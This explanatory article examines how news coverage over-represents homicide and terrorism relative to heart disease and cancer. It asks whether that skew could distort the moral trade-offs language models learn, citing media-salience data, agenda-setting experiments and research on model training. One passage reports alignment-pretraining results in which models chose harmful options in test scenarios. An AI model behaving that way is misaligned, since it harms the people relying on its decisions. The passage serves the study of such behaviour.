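# How news coverage could distort the moral weightings that language models learn from text

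## What does it mean for news coverage to distort a model's moral weightings?

A large language model is a computer program that learns to write and answer questions from huge amounts of human text. That text includes news and people's reactions to it, and news covers some harms far more than others. Suppose a county health department asks a model to help divide a prevention budget between a programme against homicide and a programme against heart disease. Heart disease kills many more people, but the articles and comments the model learned from discuss homicide much more often. If the model recommends a generous share for the homicide programme, its advice may reflect a defensible view about violence, but it may also reflect how often newspapers write about murder.

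Media salience is easy to confuse with moral weighting. Media salience is how often and how prominently outlets cover a subject. Moral weighting is how much a person or model counts one harm, person or cause against another when they conflict. Researchers who study human audiences make a similar distinction. For example, in *Agenda Setting Effects and Attitude Strength*, Kiousis and McCombs (2004) treated media attention to 11 political figures, the public salience of those figures and the strength of people's attitudes towards them as separate variables, then looked for links between them.

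Most people never put a number on a moral weighting, but GiveWell, an organisation that evaluates charities, does. It sets the value of doubling one person's consumption for a year at 1. On that scale, the value of saving a life is 84 for a newborn, peaks at 134 between the ages of five and nine, and then falls gradually with age to 12. GiveWell's *Research on Moral Weights* (2019) includes uncomfortable questions, such as whether a charity that can avert only one death should choose a two-year-old's or a sixty-year-old's. Declining to answer does not help much. As IDinsight's *Advancing the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods* points out, everyone who divides limited money among programmes is already assigning values to the outcomes. A model that recommends a split is also assigning values, whether or not a number appears in its answer.

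### How a model comes to make moral judgments

Developers train a language model in two stages, described in *Notice On Model Training* (2024) by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. In the first and largest stage, pretraining, the developer breaks a huge body of writing into tokens, which are chunks of a few characters each, and the model learns to predict which token comes next. Nobody marks which passages matter or which moral claims are true. But to predict the next words of an editorial about a shooting, a model needs some grasp of how people write about shootings, including whom they blame and how strongly.

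Post-training is the later training that shapes how the model answers, using examples, ratings or written principles. In one common version, the model produces several answers to the same question, human reviewers score them, and further training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Anthropic also trains its models on *Claude's Constitution*, a long statement of intended values. In it, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) expect the model's reasoning to draw on human concepts by default, because human text plays such a large part in its training. They also concede that training may leave a model with flawed values that nobody intended.

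There is decent evidence that much of what models learn about morality comes from pretraining. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) examined the internal activity of 14 models, some only pretrained and some also post-trained, for five kinds of moral concern: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. The models distinguished the five in roughly the way human readers do. That structure came from pretraining, and post-training changed parts of it. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) elicited moral judgments from pretrained models without human labels, by searching for a set of answers consistent with one another. Models fine-tuned on those answers did at least as well as models fine-tuned on human labels.

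Neither result concerns how a model weighs one harm against another. A model can have a good concept of care and still give some victims too much weight. But ordinary text does carry information about how people feel about particular dangers. *Predicting Risk Perception* used patterns of word use to predict participants' risk ratings, including ratings for hazards that were not in the data used to fit the method. A system that learns from such text could learn how the public feels about a danger along with the facts about it.

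### Four things that coverage could change

Coverage could affect the advice a model gives the health department in several ways. It could change which issues the model raises unprompted, so that a request for the county's main health problems brings up gun violence but not high blood pressure. It could change the model's estimate of how common a harm is, or how wrong or severe it rates a single instance, such as one killing or one fatal heart attack. It could also change how the model trades one harm against another, in this case how many deaths from heart disease it treats as equal to one homicide when the department cannot fund both programmes.

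Only the severity judgment and the trade-off are moral weightings in the strict sense. Raising an issue is a matter of attention, and an estimate of frequency is a factual claim that a mortality table can correct. A model's severity judgments also need not determine its trade-offs. It might rate murder as far worse than a preventable heart attack and still recommend funding the two programmes strictly by deaths averted.

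However, errors of attention and of fact can change a decision just as much. Suppose a million dollars would avert either four homicides or ten deaths from heart disease. A model with accurate estimates that counts every death equally chooses the heart programme. If it overestimates the number of homicides threefold, and so estimates that the money would avert twelve, it chooses the homicide programme. It makes the same choice if its estimates are accurate but it counts each homicide as three deaths. A model with accurate estimates and equal weights also chooses the homicide programme if it never mentions heart disease.

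People are known to make the factual error too. The background review in *CogBias* (2026), a study of cognitive bias in language models, cites classic findings that people overestimate the rates of memorable hazards such as homicides and plane crashes, and other work that links this tendency to the media. So an evaluator who sees a model favour the homicide programme cannot tell from that choice alone whether the model's facts or its moral weightings are wrong.

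One way to separate the two comes from emergency medicine. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of patients and asked in separate queries how likely the patient was to need emergency care and what the patient should do. They used the pairs of answers to work out a cost ratio, R, which is the number of unnecessary referrals a model treats as equal to one missed emergency. If p is the probability of an emergency and harm is measured in unnecessary referrals, the expected harm is p × R from sending the patient home and 1 − p from referring them. Referral is therefore better when p is greater than 1/(1 + R). A model that refers patients once its own estimate passes about 9% is behaving as though R were 10, while a threshold of 50% implies an R of 1.

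The models ranked patients by need accurately, scoring between 0.95 and 0.99 on the clearest cases, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. But their default cost ratios varied widely between models and changed with how much reasoning the researchers allowed. ChatGPT Health, a consumer product, had caught only about 48% of true emergencies in an earlier test. When Yamin and colleagues told GPT-5-mini, the model it reportedly runs on, to treat a missed emergency as five or ten times as bad as a needless visit, the share of emergencies it caught rose by roughly half, with no increase in needless referrals. They could not reproduce the product exactly, and the default ratio did not explain all of its poor performance. The experiment did not involve the media, but it shows that a model can have an unstated weighting that its factual accuracy does not reveal, and the same two-question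 method would work on homicide and heart disease.

### When a difference counts as a distortion

News coverage distorts a model's moral weighting when it causes that weighting to differ from considered judgment. Considered judgment is the view people reach when they are impartial and have the relevant facts and enough time, and that they still hold after reflection.

A model might treat one homicide as equal to three deaths from heart disease. That ratio alone doesn't show that news coverage distorted the model's weighting. Homicide victims tend to be much younger, and on GiveWell's scale age alone can change the value of a life by a factor of eleven. Many people would add, on reflection, that a killing wrongs its victim in a way that a disease does not, and that it frightens a neighbourhood. Others would count every death the same. The model's weighting is fine if considered judgment settles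 near three to one, however much crime reporting went into it. If considered judgment instead settles near one to one, the weighting is an error, but coverage is only one possible cause. The reviewers who scored the model's answers may have held the same view, or the wording of the question may have led to that answer.

The causal part can be stated by comparing two models. A developer trains one on text as it stands and the other on text that covers homicide and heart disease in proportion to the deaths they cause, with everything else the same. Suppose the ordinary model gives a homicide the weight of three heart-disease deaths, the rebalanced model gives it the weight of one and a half, and the right weight on considered judgment is one. The ordinary model is then off by two, and coverage accounts for one and a half of that. Coverage can also influence a model without distorting its weightings.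 For example, heavy reporting on a neglected abuse might bring them closer to considered judgment.

Running this comparison at the scale of a leading commercial model would be very expensive. Even the small models in *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) each took about 20,000 hours of processor time on high-end chips to pretrain. Most of the available evidence therefore comes from cheaper substitutes, each of which addresses one part of the process.

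### The links from coverage to a decision

For the health department to receive distorted advice, five things must all hold:

1. Coverage is skewed, so that the attention a harm gets departs from its scale.
2. The skew reaches the training text.
3. The model absorbs the skew as a weighting, and not merely as knowledge of what newspapers print.
4. Post-training leaves it in place.
5. It shows in the model's decisions.

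News coverage affects a model's trade-offs only if every step between them holds. No known study has followed a single subject through all of these steps, so the case for the effect rests on partial evidence.

Training text may not be as skewed as the news, because it also includes reference works and medical writing, and developers choose what to keep. Tice and colleagues filtered their training data for discussion of AI systems, and their blocklist caught 9.3% of it. A developer could filter homicide coverage in a similar way.

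The same experiment is good evidence that models absorb what a text emphasises. The researchers added invented documents about AI systems behaving well, which made up about 1% of the training text. The model trained with them chose the harmful option in 9% of test scenarios, compared with 45% for a model trained without them. The lesson in those documents was fairly direct, since they showed an AI facing situations like the test scenarios and choosing correctly. A crime report contains no such lesson about how many heart patients a murder victim is worth, and it is harder to say whether the frequency of such reports could teach one.

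Findings on post-training are mixed. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied reward models, which developers build from pretrained models and use to score a language model's answers during post-training. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, a reward model built on Google's Gemma gave its top scores to versions of "Love", while one built on Meta's Llama preferred "Freedom". The same developer had trained both on the same human preferences. When the researchers trained their own pairs of reward models on identical data, the gap narrowed early and then stopped narrowing. Training on more than about 100,000 human comparisons largely removed the gap between Gemma and Llama, but reward models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both.

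Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, attribute more influence to post-training. They tracked models' stances on topics such as immigration and abortion, and found that supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, largely set those stances, often very early in the process. Fine-tuning the same starting model on two popular sets of examples produced different stances on immigration. They did not try to measure pretraining's contribution.

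Post-training can also add its own skew. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) built training sets in which anywhere from none to all of the answers matched one demographic group's majority opinion. On questions covered in training, the finished models leaned further towards the more common opinion than the data did. Supervised fine-tuning on balanced answers removed an existing lean, but a popular alternative, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, left it largely unchanged.

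These results are compatible if post-training overwrites what it addresses directly and leaves more of everything else intact. The conversations that developers train on often discuss immigration, but presumably they rarely discuss how many heart-disease deaths equal one homicide, so a skew from pretraining would be likely to survive in trade-offs of that kind. This is a conjecture, and one result from Tice and colleagues counts against any simple version of it. They pretrained another model on extra documents about AI systems behaving badly, and after post-training it behaved better than the model trained without those documents. A skew can therefore end up reversed after post-training.

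As for decisions, the nearest real counterpart to the health department's request is a budgeting experiment. Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Social Policy of Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 to divide the national social budgets of Spain and Germany among twelve areas, six times per model and country. They compared the averages with approximate figures for actual European spending:

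| Area | Models' average share | Approximate actual share |
|---|---|---|
| Pensions and older people | 15.3% (Spain), 14.1% (Germany) | 40–45% |
| Health | 18.6% | 27.5% |
| Employment | 11.2% | 5.5% |
| Housing | 8.7% | 2% |

Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán conclude that the models mirror public debate, in which housing and youth unemployment get more attention than pensions. That is plausible, but they measured neither media coverage nor training text, and there are other possible explanations. Their instructions to the models mentioned housing problems in both countries and youth unemployment in Spain. They also mentioned ageing, though this did little to raise spending on pensions. The models also had to fund education, justice and the environment, whereas in the comparison figures, pensions, health, family, unemployment, disability and housing take up nearly the whole budget. Some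 of the shortfall in pensions therefore comes from the models having more categories to fund. Actual budgets also reflect decades of pension commitments, so they are a poor guide to what people would choose on reflection.

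## How far does news coverage depart from the scale of harm?

Researchers have measured the skew for both causes of death that the county health department has to weigh. In Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025), Hannah Ritchie, Tuna Acisu and Edouard Mathieu compared what Americans died of in 2023 with what the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Fox News website covered that year. They included the 12 leading causes of death, plus homicide, drug overdoses and terrorism, which get a lot of media attention. These 15 causes accounted for 76% of US deaths. The researchers counted the articles on each cause using Media Cloud, an open database of online news.

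Heart disease and cancer caused 56% of these deaths and received 7% of the coverage. Homicide and terrorism received more than half of the coverage, although terrorism killed only 16 people in the United States that year. Fox News was somewhat more likely to mention homicide, and the New York Times to mention terrorism, but the three outlets' coverage resembled each other's far more than it resembled the mortality statistics. Balancing left-leaning and right-leaning news in a model's training text would therefore barely reduce this skew.

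### The coverage ratio

The coverage ratio is a subject's share of coverage divided by its share of the harm, in this case deaths. A ratio of 1 means coverage is proportional to harm. For heart disease and cancer together, the ratio is 7/56, or about one eighth. In the New York Times, the ratio was 43 for homicide and more than 18,000 for terrorism.

Each ratio depends on which causes are on the list, because adding a cause changes all the shares. Dividing one ratio by another removes this dependence, since the totals cancel and leave a comparison of articles per death. Dividing 43 by one eighth gives about 340, so homicide received roughly 340 times as many articles per death as heart disease or cancer.

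The comparison also depends on how harm is measured, and a count of deaths ignores the victims' ages. But even if each homicide counted as much as eleven deaths from disease, the widest gap on GiveWell's scale, homicide would still get about 30 times as much coverage for the same harm.

The terrorism figure is much less stable because its denominator is only 16 deaths. One more attack that killed 16 people would have halved the ratio if coverage had stayed the same. It is safer to conclude that the ratio is enormous than to rely on its exact value.

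A ratio of 1 isn't necessarily the right target. Our World in Data accepts that news need not match death counts, since a newspaper that constantly covered heart disease and kidney failure would bore its readers and soon close. The site's own articles don't match the scale of the world's problems either, though it would like the news to be less skewed. The ratio measures only how far coverage departs from the scale of harm, and that departure may also have a moral justification.

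### What a count of articles misses

In a method note with the same title, Acisu (2025) explains that an article counted as being about a cause of death only if it contained keywords for that cause more than once. This excluded passing mentions, such as the cause of death in an obituary. The rule often cut the number of articles by half or more, and it further reduced the already small counts for strokes, cancer and Alzheimer's disease.

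The keywords for homicide include "assault", "shooting" and "domestic violence", so the count includes a lot of violence that killed nobody. The keywords for heart disease are also broad, and include "high blood pressure" and "cardiologist". The mismatch is more serious for terrorism, because the articles could be about attacks anywhere in the world, including the 2023 Hamas attack on Israel, but the deaths are only American. Part of the 18,000 therefore comes from dividing foreign news coverage by American deaths.

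The count also included some articles because they linked to another story that contained the keywords, and it included others twice because they had two web addresses. Acisu found false positives at similar rates across all causes, so they would have little effect on the comparison between causes. When the team repeated the searches on more than 200 US news sources, cancer and COVID-19 got more coverage and terrorism slightly less, but the overall pattern was similar.

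Counting articles also leaves out prominence. A front-page investigation and a short item far down the website each count once, so the method measures only part of media salience.

The choice of categories can change the results more than any of these errors. *Actual Causes of Death in Relation to Media, Policy, and Funding Attention* (Pilar, Eyler and colleagues, 2020) looked at underlying causes such as tobacco and poor diet instead of the diseases they lead to. The rank correlation between deaths and media mentions was −0.02, so the number of people a cause killed was practically useless for predicting its rank in the coverage. Tobacco was responsible for nearly 16% of US deaths in 2017 and got the fewest mentions, about 169,000 a year, while firearms got about 841,000. But poor diet got the most, at 1.1 million. An article on diet may teach readers a lot about heart disease without naming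 it, and a search for "heart attack" would miss that article. The choice of database also mattered, since mentions rose steadily over time in Media Cloud but not in Nexis Uni, another news archive.

### Whether coverage follows changes in deaths

Isch, in *Death in the news*, describes a 2025 study that tested whether coverage rises when a danger grows, even if the amount of coverage is out of proportion. The study compared monthly US deaths from 14 risks with articles from major American publishers between 1999 and 2020. Gardiner and Allan, in *How News Coverage Distorts America’s Leading Causes of Death*, put the number of articles at 823,406. Changes in deaths accounted for only about 2% of the changes in coverage. Deaths and coverage followed similar trends for Alzheimer's disease but had no visible connection for cancer.

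Deaths from chronic disease change slowly, while coverage varies from month to month for many reasons, so deaths could never explain much of the variation in coverage. The averages are more informative. Isch found one article for every 323 deaths from heart disease and one for every three homicides, a difference of about a hundredfold. The 2023 data imply an even larger difference, more than three times as large, which suggests how much the choice of years, outlets and keywords can affect the result.

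Isch also labelled about 100 articles on each risk by the kind of remedy they discussed. Articles on dramatic risks such as homicide often discussed laws and policies. Articles on chronic illness had a more neutral tone and focused on what individuals could do, such as exercising or losing weight. This second skew could matter to the health department as much as the first. A model that learned from such text might associate homicide with public programmes and heart disease with personal habits. It might then favour the homicide programme even if it had the exact death toll for each cause.

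### News values

The skew is fairly predictable, because editors select stories for features, known as news values, that have little to do with the total number of people harmed. In *The Structure of Foreign News*, Galtung and Ruge (1965) compared world events to radio stations all broadcasting at once, considered which signals a listener would pick out, and arrived at the classic list of twelve factors.

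News coverage depends partly on timing. A murder happens between two issues of a daily paper, so a reporter can tell the whole story the next morning. A dam takes years to build and makes the news only when it opens. Timing also helps explain why so much news is bad, because harm fits a daily schedule better than progress does. A fatal accident takes seconds, while bringing up a child takes many years. The fall in death rates from heart disease is both slow and good, so it is very poorly suited to newspaper coverage.

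Other news values produce skews of their own:

| News value | What gains coverage | What loses it |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise | Rare dangers, such as terrorism | Deaths that happen every day |
| Focus on persons | Harms with a culprit or a named victim | Harms that arise from social conditions |
| Elite people | Leaders and celebrities | Everybody else |
| Elite or familiar nations | Events in rich or culturally close countries | Similar events in poor or distant ones |
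| Clear meaning | Events with one obvious interpretation | Harms with tangled or disputed causes |
| Continuity | Stories already in the headlines | Equally serious harms that have yet to get there |

Galtung and Ruge expected an event that scored low on one factor to need a high score on another to become news. They studied how four Norwegian newspapers covered crises in Congo, Cuba and Cyprus. Top leaders featured in 47% of reports for the Congolese side and 15% for the Belgian side, which fits the idea that people in a distant country must be powerful to get noticed. Galtung (2020) later observed that ordinary people in poor countries make the news through something extremely negative, such as a major earthquake or a war, while a royal birth is enough for the elite of a rich country.

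They also predicted that the bias would compound, though the original paper did not test this. In their account, journalists choose events that fit the criteria and then emphasize whatever made them fit. News agencies, editors and readers each do the same with what reaches them. If they are right, the posts and comments that people write about the news could be more skewed than the news itself, and a language model learns from both.

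Harcup and O'Neill (2001), in *What Is News?*, checked Galtung and Ruge's twelve factors against 1,276 lead stories from three British newspapers. Threshold, the factor closest to scale, appeared in 173 stories and ranked tenth. References to elite people, who were often soap stars and footballers, appeared in 588. Harcup and O'Neill replaced the list with ten values, including celebrity, entertainment and good news. In *What is news?* (2016), they applied the new list to 711 lead stories from ten newspapers. Bad news ranked first, with 442 stories, surprise ranked second, and magnitude, which had replaced threshold, ranked seventh.

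They then expanded the list to fifteen. One addition was shareability, or how likely people are to share a story on social media. A former Guardian website editor associated it with content that makes people laugh or makes them angry. Among 25 of the most shared stories in 2014, 17 were entertaining, 14 were bad news and only three concerned powerful people. That sample is tiny, and all these counts depend on how the researchers interpreted published stories. The counts also leave out stories that editors turned down, so they are better evidence of what news contains than of why editors chose it.

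Harcup and O'Neill ask in passing which is bigger, 20 deaths in ten road accidents or five deaths in one rail crash. Editors judge the size of each event separately, which explains much of how the news covers heart disease. Nearly 2,000 Americans die of it every day, but each death is a separate event, and few would interest anyone outside the family.

### Disasters and attacks in other countries

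Cai, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Identifying and Investigating Global News Coverage of Critical Events* that coverage of disasters follows the death toll much more closely than coverage of diseases does, as we would expect if scale counts mainly within a single event. They searched about 42 million articles in English, Spanish and French for reports of 188 natural disasters and 282 terrorist attacks that occurred in the first half of 2020. They filtered the articles by keyword and date, then used a language model to check whether each remaining article discussed the event, which left 27,441 articles. Most events got very little coverage, and a few got a great deal.

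The researchers used regressions to estimate how strongly each of several factors was associated with coverage when the others were held fixed. For American coverage of events abroad, the number of deaths was the strongest statistically significant predictor for both disasters and attacks. The size of the affected country's economy also mattered. They estimated that a disaster in Nigeria would have to kill ten times as many people as one in Russia to get the same American coverage, and a terrorist attack 21 times as many. Eisensee and Strömberg had found that African countries were at a disadvantage in older US television news, but in the 2020 data national wealth seemed to explain this better than geography did.

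Trade with the affected country is a less certain factor. Cai and colleagues describe it as the best predictor of American coverage of attacks, but its effect in that regression was not statistically significant. In their wider comparison of reporting countries, trade had a significant effect on coverage of attacks in all three languages, but not on coverage of disasters.

Individual cases can differ greatly from the averages. Taal volcano in the Philippines killed one person, according to the disaster records, and drew 2,617 articles. Cyclone Amphan killed 90 people in India and drew 2,723. Wealth can't explain why coverage was so similar, since India has a much larger economy. Eruptions are rarer than storms and make better pictures. They can also drive many people from their homes without killing them, and death counts don't include that harm.

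The six months studied were unusual because COVID-19 was taking over the news, and the researchers filled in some missing death counts with an average. Still, the results fit the theory of news values well, and they suggest that a model learning from English-language news would be trained on coverage skewed by country as well as by cause of death. Acisu found a similar skew when comparing US coverage with deaths worldwide. Malaria and tuberculosis, which kill very large numbers of people outside the United States, received almost no coverage. Reporting of wars is also uneven between countries, and reporting of missing people is uneven between victims.

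### Deaths in fiction

Films also misrepresent how often people die from different causes. *Hollywood's misrepresentation of death* (Beauregard, Danforth and Dodds, 2024) compared US deaths in 2021 with film deaths from Cinemorgue, a fan wiki that records how characters die. Heart disease caused about 1% of the film deaths and 19.6% of the real ones, while suicide caused 3.9% of film deaths and 1.4% of real ones.

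The researchers also conclude that films over-represent accidents, but this is true only among deaths from the leading causes they tracked. Accidents made up 2.1% of all film deaths and 6.4% of real deaths, so films under-represent them when all deaths are counted. More than 92% of film deaths fell outside the tracked causes, into a category called "other". Murders presumably make up much of that category, but homicide was not tracked separately, so its coverage ratio can't be calculated from the data. The wiki also depends on what fans choose to record, and it includes films from many countries and decades.

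Even so, heart disease is too underrepresented for these problems to fully explain. A developer might well collect plot summaries, reviews and fan wikis for pretraining, and filtering out crime reporting would not remove them.

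## Does coverage change what people think is important?

Skewed coverage would distort a model's moral weightings less if readers corrected for it. But if crime reporting makes people worry more about crime, the model can learn the skew from their posts and comments as well as from the news articles, and also from the scores that reviewers give its answers in post-training.

Agenda-setting is the influence of media coverage on which issues people consider important. In the best-known statement of the idea, Bernard Cohen wrote in 1963 that the press is often unsuccessful in telling people what to think but "stunningly successful" in telling them what to think about. By this account, steady crime reporting in the health department's county would move violence up residents' list of local problems, even if their views on policing and sentencing stayed the same.

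### Comparisons of coverage and opinion

Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw (1972) carried out the founding study during the 1968 presidential campaign. They asked 100 registered but undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, what concerned them most, regardless of what politicians were saying. The answers correlated highly with the issues that newspapers, magazines and television were covering. Most later comparisons of this kind have produced correlations of 0.5 or more, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match.

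A correlation can't show whether coverage or concern came first. Editors choose stories they expect readers to care about, and a riot or a war can raise coverage and concern together. The Chapel Hill study also compared the priorities of voters as a group with those of the media, so it did not show that any particular voter had picked up an issue from the news.

To account for real events, G. Ray Funkhouser's *The Issues of the Sixties* (1973) compared news coverage of the decade's major issues with both public opinion and actual conditions. Coverage in news magazines had a correlation of 0.78 with answers to the Gallup poll's question about the most important problem facing the country, but it was a poor guide to actual conditions. In *Trends in Media Coverage of the Issues of the ′60s*, Funkhouser (1973) concluded that prominent issues did not necessarily deserve attention at the time they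 received it.

Funkhouser's results make it more likely that coverage was influencing opinion, because if events had driven both, both should have followed events. But a president or a protest movement could have brought an issue to reporters and the public at the same time.

### Experiments with altered newscasts

By the early 1980s some researchers doubted that the effect existed. Iyengar, Peters and Kinder (1982), in *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News Programs*, judged that Cohen's claim that the press is "stunningly successful" in telling people what to think about went well beyond the evidence. The most sophisticated survey they knew of had found only modest effects, which varied with context for no clear reason. They therefore ran experiments in which they altered the television news that participants watched.

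The researchers recruited residents of New Haven, Connecticut, through classified advertisements and paid them $20 to watch television news at Yale on four consecutive days. Participants believed they were seeing the previous evening's broadcast, but in most broadcasts the researchers had replaced a story in the middle with an older one about a chosen problem. Participants filled in a questionnaire the day before the first broadcast and again the day after the last. It asked how important each of eight national problems was, whether the government should do more about it even if taxes rose, how much the participant cared about it and how much they talked about it. The four answers for each problem added up to a score between 4 and 20.

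In the first experiment, 13 people saw 18 minutes of stories about weaknesses in American defence and 15 people saw none. After adjustment for starting scores, concern about defence was about 1.7 points higher in the first group than in the second. Defence rose from sixth to second in the first group's ranking of the eight problems and did not move in the second group's. In the second experiment, each of 44 people saw stories on defence, pollution or inflation. Pollution rose from fifth to second among those who saw stories about pollution, and defence rose from sixth to fourth among those who saw stories about defence. Stories about inflation had no effect, probably because participants already rated its importance at 18.5 out of 20.

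Random assignment makes these experiments much better evidence of cause than the Chapel Hill survey. But the samples were tiny, and the effective sample sizes were even smaller than the number of participants, because the researchers assigned whole viewing sessions of five to ten people rather than individuals. Participants answered the second questionnaire only 24 hours after the last broadcast, so the experiments can't show how long the change lasted.

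Participants who recalled more of the inserted stories did not become more concerned than those who recalled less. Participants who disputed the stories, for instance by noting that one about toxic waste gave no evidence of a link to lung disease, were less affected. People who knew more about politics were more likely to do this.

Iyengar and colleagues also tested for priming, in which coverage changes the standards people use to reach an overall judgment. Priming is closer than agenda-setting to a change in a weighting. They asked participants to rate President Carter's performance on each problem and as a whole, then measured how closely the two ratings went together:

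| Problem (second experiment) | Correlation among people who saw stories about it | Correlation among everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Defence | 0.88 | 0.53 |
| Pollution | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| Inflation | 0.63 | 0.39 |

With about 15 people in each group, the smaller differences could easily be due to chance. One result from the first experiment was also strongly opposite to what was expected. Ratings of Carter on defence were almost unrelated to ratings of his competence among people who had seen the defence stories, but fairly strongly related among those who hadn't.

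The stories behind the inflation result did not change how important people said inflation was. If the result is real, coverage can make an issue count for more in people's judgments without changing how important they say it is. An evaluator who only asked a model to rate the importance of homicide and heart disease could miss such a shift.

### Real articles at random times

In laboratory studies, people watch what the researchers show them. King, Schneer and White wanted to know the effect of ordinary publication, so for *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas* (2017) they spent years persuading news outlets to let them choose when real articles would run. The outlets were mostly small, and 33 of them took part in the main experiments.

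In each of 35 experiments, two to five outlets agreed on a subject within a broad policy area, such as immigration, abortion or climate, and wrote their own articles about it. The researchers picked two consecutive weeks in which they expected similar news and randomly chose one for publishing the articles. They then counted Twitter posts on the whole policy area in both weeks.

About three extra articles raised the number of posts in the policy area by 19.4% on the first day. The number of people posting rose by 23.9% that day, so the increase did not come only from regular posters writing more. Over the week the articles led to 13,166 additional posts, or 62.7% of a normal day's volume, and the effect had disappeared by the sixth day. The effect was about the same for Democrats and Republicans, for men and women, and across regions.

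This is the best causal evidence that coverage changes what people talk about in public. It is also directly relevant to training text, because a few articles in small publications produced thousands of posts that a developer might later collect. Larger outlets may have much larger effects. When the New York Times reported on fracking and drinking water at a quiet moment, discussion of water quality rose by more than 300% for a day, but King and colleagues did not randomise that story.

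However, somebody may post about abortion because an article annoyed them, without considering the issue any more important than before. The balance of opinion in the posts moved 2.3 percentage points toward the views in the articles, but this could be because different people spoke up rather than because anyone changed their mind. The articles also had to stay relevant for several weeks, which ruled out breaking news. Most reports of murders are breaking news, so their effect could be quite different.

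Experiments in Germany suggest that news changes readers' factual knowledge much more than their political views. *Experimental Evidence on the (Limited) Influence of Reputable Media Outlets* (Anand, King and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments run with Focus Online, a very large news site, on crime, the economy, the environment and gender equity. Each had between 3,251 and 4,296 participants and randomly varied whether they saw true or false news, and whether it appeared as ordinary news or sponsored content. Whether the news was true or false had large effects on factual knowledge, but its effects on political attitudes and policy preferences were close to zero, at least in the short term.

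Anand and colleagues varied whether the news was true, not how much of it there was, so they did not test agenda-setting. A reader who learns that crime is falling may still think crime deserves the most attention. But the study's results are evidence against the idea that readers pick up values from an article as readily as facts.

### Disaster relief and competing news

*News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (Eisensee and Strömberg, 2007) traced the effect of news coverage on the US government's decisions to send disaster relief. It begins with two storms in India. The first reportedly killed 278 people in May 1999. On the same day, a student near Atlanta shot and wounded six classmates, a month after the Columbine massacre. The American television networks covered the shooting but did not cover the storm, and its victims received no US government relief. About a year earlier,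 when there was less competing news, the networks had covered a storm that killed 250 people, and the US ambassador declared it a disaster two days later.

Two cases could be a coincidence, so they analysed 5,212 natural disasters that struck 143 countries between 1968 and 2002. The US Office of Foreign Disaster Assistance gave relief in 19% of them, and the evening news covered around 10%. Comparing covered disasters with the rest would be misleading, because worse disasters are more likely to get both coverage and aid, so they needed something that affected coverage but not the need for help.

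They found two such things. One was the Olympic Games, which take up airtime but are unrelated to whether an earthquake has just struck Peru. The other was what they called news pressure, the number of minutes a typical evening broadcast spent on its top three news segments. On the day a jury acquitted O.J. Simpson of murder, the three main networks spent an average of 16 and a half minutes of a half-hour programme on their top three segments, which left little room for other news.

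A disaster during the Olympics was about 5 percentage points less likely to make the news and about 6 points less likely to receive relief. It needed three times as many deaths to have the same chance of relief as a disaster on an ordinary day. A disaster that happened when competing news was heaviest needed about six times as many deaths as one that happened when it was lightest.

Coverage makes no difference to whether the United States sends relief after some disasters. For example, it was certain to respond to the 2004 Indian Ocean earthquake whatever the networks did. On average, coverage raised the chance of relief by no more than about 16 percentage points. For borderline disasters, which make the news only when little else is happening, the estimated increase was around 70 points, with a standard error of 25 points. The effect on these disasters was therefore probably large, but its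 size is very uncertain.

Big news might distract officials as well as journalists, so Eisensee and Strömberg checked for this in several ways. When they left out the four summer Games that had caused political trouble, the link between the Olympics and relief remained just as strong. When they left out the one-third of observations with the highest news pressure in each year, the estimated effect of coverage on relief barely changed, although it became less precise.

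The study could not establish why coverage affected relief. Viewers may have lobbied politicians. Officials may have wanted good publicity, or they may have taken coverage as a sign that Americans cared. Coverage may also have made people care more, and only this possibility is agenda-setting in the strict sense.

Whatever the mechanism, the officials in effect counted a death during the Olympics as about a third of a death at another time. Presumably none of them would have defended that ratio on reflection, so the case for calling this a distortion is much stronger than it is for homicide and heart disease.

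Eisensee and Strömberg also estimated how many people would have to die in different places, and in different kinds of disaster, for the networks to be equally likely to cover the event:

| Region | Deaths for equal coverage | Type of disaster | Deaths for equal coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 1 | Volcano | 1 |
| South and Central America | 3 | Earthquake | 2 |
| Asia | 43 | Flood | 674 |
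| Africa | 45 | Drought | 2,395 |
| Pacific | 91 | Food shortage | 38,920 |

The regional figures control for the type of disaster and the number of people killed and affected, and the figures for each disaster type control for the country. Both sets of figures describe the chance of coverage, not how much American officials or viewers valued each life.

The largest figures are also very sensitive to errors in the estimates. A tenfold rise in deaths increased the chance of coverage by only about ten percentage points, so making up for even a modest gap in coverage takes many times more deaths. Changing the estimate for food shortages by one standard error would multiply or divide the figure of 38,920 by about five.

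The ordering of disaster types is more reliable than the numbers. Fetzer and Garg (2025) found a similar ordering in 135 million articles from 466 news sources in 123 countries. Earthquakes, accidents and wildfires drew a lot of attention abroad, while floods, droughts and extreme temperatures drew less.

### Estimates of how often things kill

Residents might give homicide a high priority simply because they think it is common. The classic evidence is from Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), who asked Americans to estimate how many people die each year from 41 causes. They concluded that people overestimate deaths from dramatic causes, such as homicide and tornadoes, and underestimate deaths from quiet ones, such as diabetes and heart disease. Newspaper coverage was similarly skewed. Papers reported homicide 9.6 times as often as suicide, although homicide killed 23% fewer people.

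Textbooks have repeated the conclusion, and many blame the media. But Lichtenstein and colleagues never tested statistically whether people's errors differed between dramatic and undramatic causes. Pachur (2024) ran that test in *The perception of dramatic risks*, using their data from 74 people and data from two later studies, one of 45 people in Germany and one of 85 in Switzerland. All three studies had measured both people's estimates and media coverage.

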